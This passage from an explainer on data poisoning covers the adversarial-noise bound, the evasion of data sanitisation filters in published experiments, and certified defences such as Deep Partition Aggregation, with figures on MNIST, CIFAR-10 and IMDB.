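To see why, suppose one kind of input makes up a share ε of the genuine data, and two candidate rules differ only on that kind. The adversary supplies a share β of all examples, each of that kind and with the opposite label. Genuine examples of that kind then make up a share (1 − β)ε. The two labels are equally common when β = (1 − β)ε, which rearranges to the bound. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess.

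A learner can get its error below 10% only if the adversary controls less than 9.1% of the examples. For an error below 1%, the limit is just under 1%. With random flips, Angluin and Laird's method still works at a noise rate of 49% if it has enough data. The adversary is harder to tolerate because it can concentrate all its corrupted examples on one kind of input, while random flips are spread across every kind. An adversary who could choose which genuine labels to flip would need only about half as many corrupted examples, since flipping half the labels on one kind of input leaves them evenly split.

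### Sanitising the data and certifying predictions

Data sanitisation, the usual practical defence, removes training examples that look anomalous. It uses the same signals as filters for honest mistakes, but an attacker can anticipate these signals and avoid producing them.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimated how much damage any attack could do to a classifier trained on data that had passed through such a filter. Two image datasets were resistant even with a simple filter, but on IMDB film reviews, adding 3% planted examples could raise the test error from 12% to 23%.

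In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same researchers designed attacks to evade several common filters. With 3% planted examples, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews reached 29%. The attacks got past detectors based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. Planted examples can reinforce one another, which lets them pass a filter that checks whether similar examples agree. A sanitiser's record against random errors or earlier attacks is therefore poor evidence of how it will do against an attacker who knows how it works.

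Some defences work without detecting the planted examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to split the training data into many parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A planted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 160 of 250 models vote "cat" and 60 vote "dog". Each changed vote narrows the lead of 100 by at most two, so 49 planted examples can't change the answer, whatever they contain. This is a certificate, a guarantee for a particular prediction that holds against every attack up to a given size.

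The guarantee lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. For half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the correct answer against more than 500 planted images on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could change labels but not images, a version that also trained every model on all the images without their labels tolerated over 600 changed labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

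Such a certificate also covers honest mistakes, even when they follow a pattern, because it makes no assumption about where the errors come from. The difficulty is that there can be many of them, as in CIFAR-10N, where a single worker's labels contain more than 8,000 errors.
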